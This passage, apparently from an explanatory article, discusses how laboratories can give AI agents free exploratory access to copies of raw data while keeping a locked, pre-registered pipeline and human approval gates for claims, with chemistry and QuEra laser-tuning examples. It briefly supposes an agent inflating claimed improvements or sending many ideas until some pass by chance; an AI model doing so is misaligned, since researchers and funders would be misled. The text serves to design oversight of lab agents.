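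The better solution is to ask people for approval less often. Automatic checks can handle requests within agreed limits while people judge unusual or irreversible ones, as the trapped-ion filter does. But standing approvals can become outdated. That filter stores the scripts it has approved, so an operator who tightens a limit has to cancel the affected approvals by hand.

### Two routes for the same data

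A laboratory can allow free analysis and still protect its results by separating two routes. On the exploratory route, the agent gets a copy of every raw file and may run any code on the copies in a sandbox. On the locked route, the fixed pipeline processes registered runs under a plan recorded in advance, and only results from this route may support a claim.

Suppose version 2.2 of the pipeline gives a mean ratio of 0.48 for the current reaction conditions and 0.54 for new ones. The two routes would work as follows:

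1. The agent examines its copies and notices a small shoulder on the product's peak in the wells with the new conditions. Its own script attributes the shoulder to a by-product and, without it, gives a ratio of 0.49.
2. The agent proposes version 2.3, which separates the two compounds. A reviewer tests it on reference samples, including some with the by-product added.
3. The laboratory fixes a new plan that names version 2.3, then prepares a fresh plate.
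4. The locked pipeline processes the fresh plate and signs the results.
5. The report bases its claim on the fresh plate. It also gives 0.54 and 0.49 from the first plate, labelled with their versions, and marks the 0.49 as exploratory.

The fresh plate serves as held-out data for the new method. Its 24 injections take four hours, plus the time to prepare the plate. In this case the agent's freedom prevents a false claim, because version 2.2 would have kept counting the by-product as product.

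QuEra tested its laser tuning in a similar way. An agent adjusted 12 settings and reduced the error signal it was optimising from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts, about tenfold, according to noze. A specialist then retuned the laser without seeing the agent's result, and QuEra compared the two tunings on an instrument that the optimisation had no access to. They were indistinguishable except for a resonance near 220 kHz, which the agent had suppressed and the specialist had missed. A measure of the laser's linewidth, the spread of its frequency, improved from 58 to 21 kHz, a factor of 2.8. The two improvements aren't directly comparable because they are in different quantities, but only the linewidth was measured outside the agent's optimisation. The comparison was made by one company on its own equipment.

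#### Where the two routes break down

The arrangement suits analysis better than control, because a laboratory can copy a file but not an instrument. QuEra's testbed contained about $0.7 million of hardware. A group with a single LC–MS has to explore on the same machine that produces its reported results, and every exploratory injection uses up sample and wears the column. A simulator is cheaper, but the virtual instruments in Cai and colleagues' benchmark leave out drift and hysteresis (the dependence of a reading on earlier settings), and an agent needs practice with both.

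Some decisions also have to be made during the measurement. According to Anthropic, an agent at the University of Washington watches the curves from a qPCR, a reaction that copies DNA in repeated cycles, and stops the reaction at the right moment. If the stopping point affects the result, the laboratory has to set a rule for it beforehand. Otherwise the agent's judgment influences the raw data, and later processing can't remove that influence.

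If a sample is too scarce for a second plate, the laboratory can hide half of the measurements from the agent and use them for the locked route. The confidence interval is then about 41% wider than it would be with all the measurements, so the laboratory may miss a modest improvement.

If the agent sends many ideas to the locked route, some may pass by chance, so the report should state how many it sent. Software also can't stop a chemist from reading an exploratory ratio of 0.58 in the agent's notes and telling a funder about it before the locked result arrives.

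### How to measure the cost

Wang and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and QuEra did not run the same agent on the same task with only its permissions changed. Cai and colleagues' analysis test comes closest, but it also changed the data and the task. Wang and colleagues plan to compare their agent's calibrations with those of the laboratory's hand-written programs. That comparison will show whether the agent is good enough to use, but not how much better it would be without the gate.

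A chemistry laboratory could compare these restrictions cheaply by replaying saved files, as the Toronto group did with its 28-well plate. The same agent would receive the same plates with summaries, derived data, raw data or free analysis code, and start each trial with no memory of the others. The laboratory would count how many planted faults the agent found and check how far its claimed improvements exceeded those in held-out data. If raw data helped the agent find more faults without inflating its claims, there would be little reason to withhold them. If raw data also inflated its claims, the laboratory could still provide them, but only on the exploratory route. Free control code would need a separate trial on a real instrument, because saved files contain no results for settings that nobody used.
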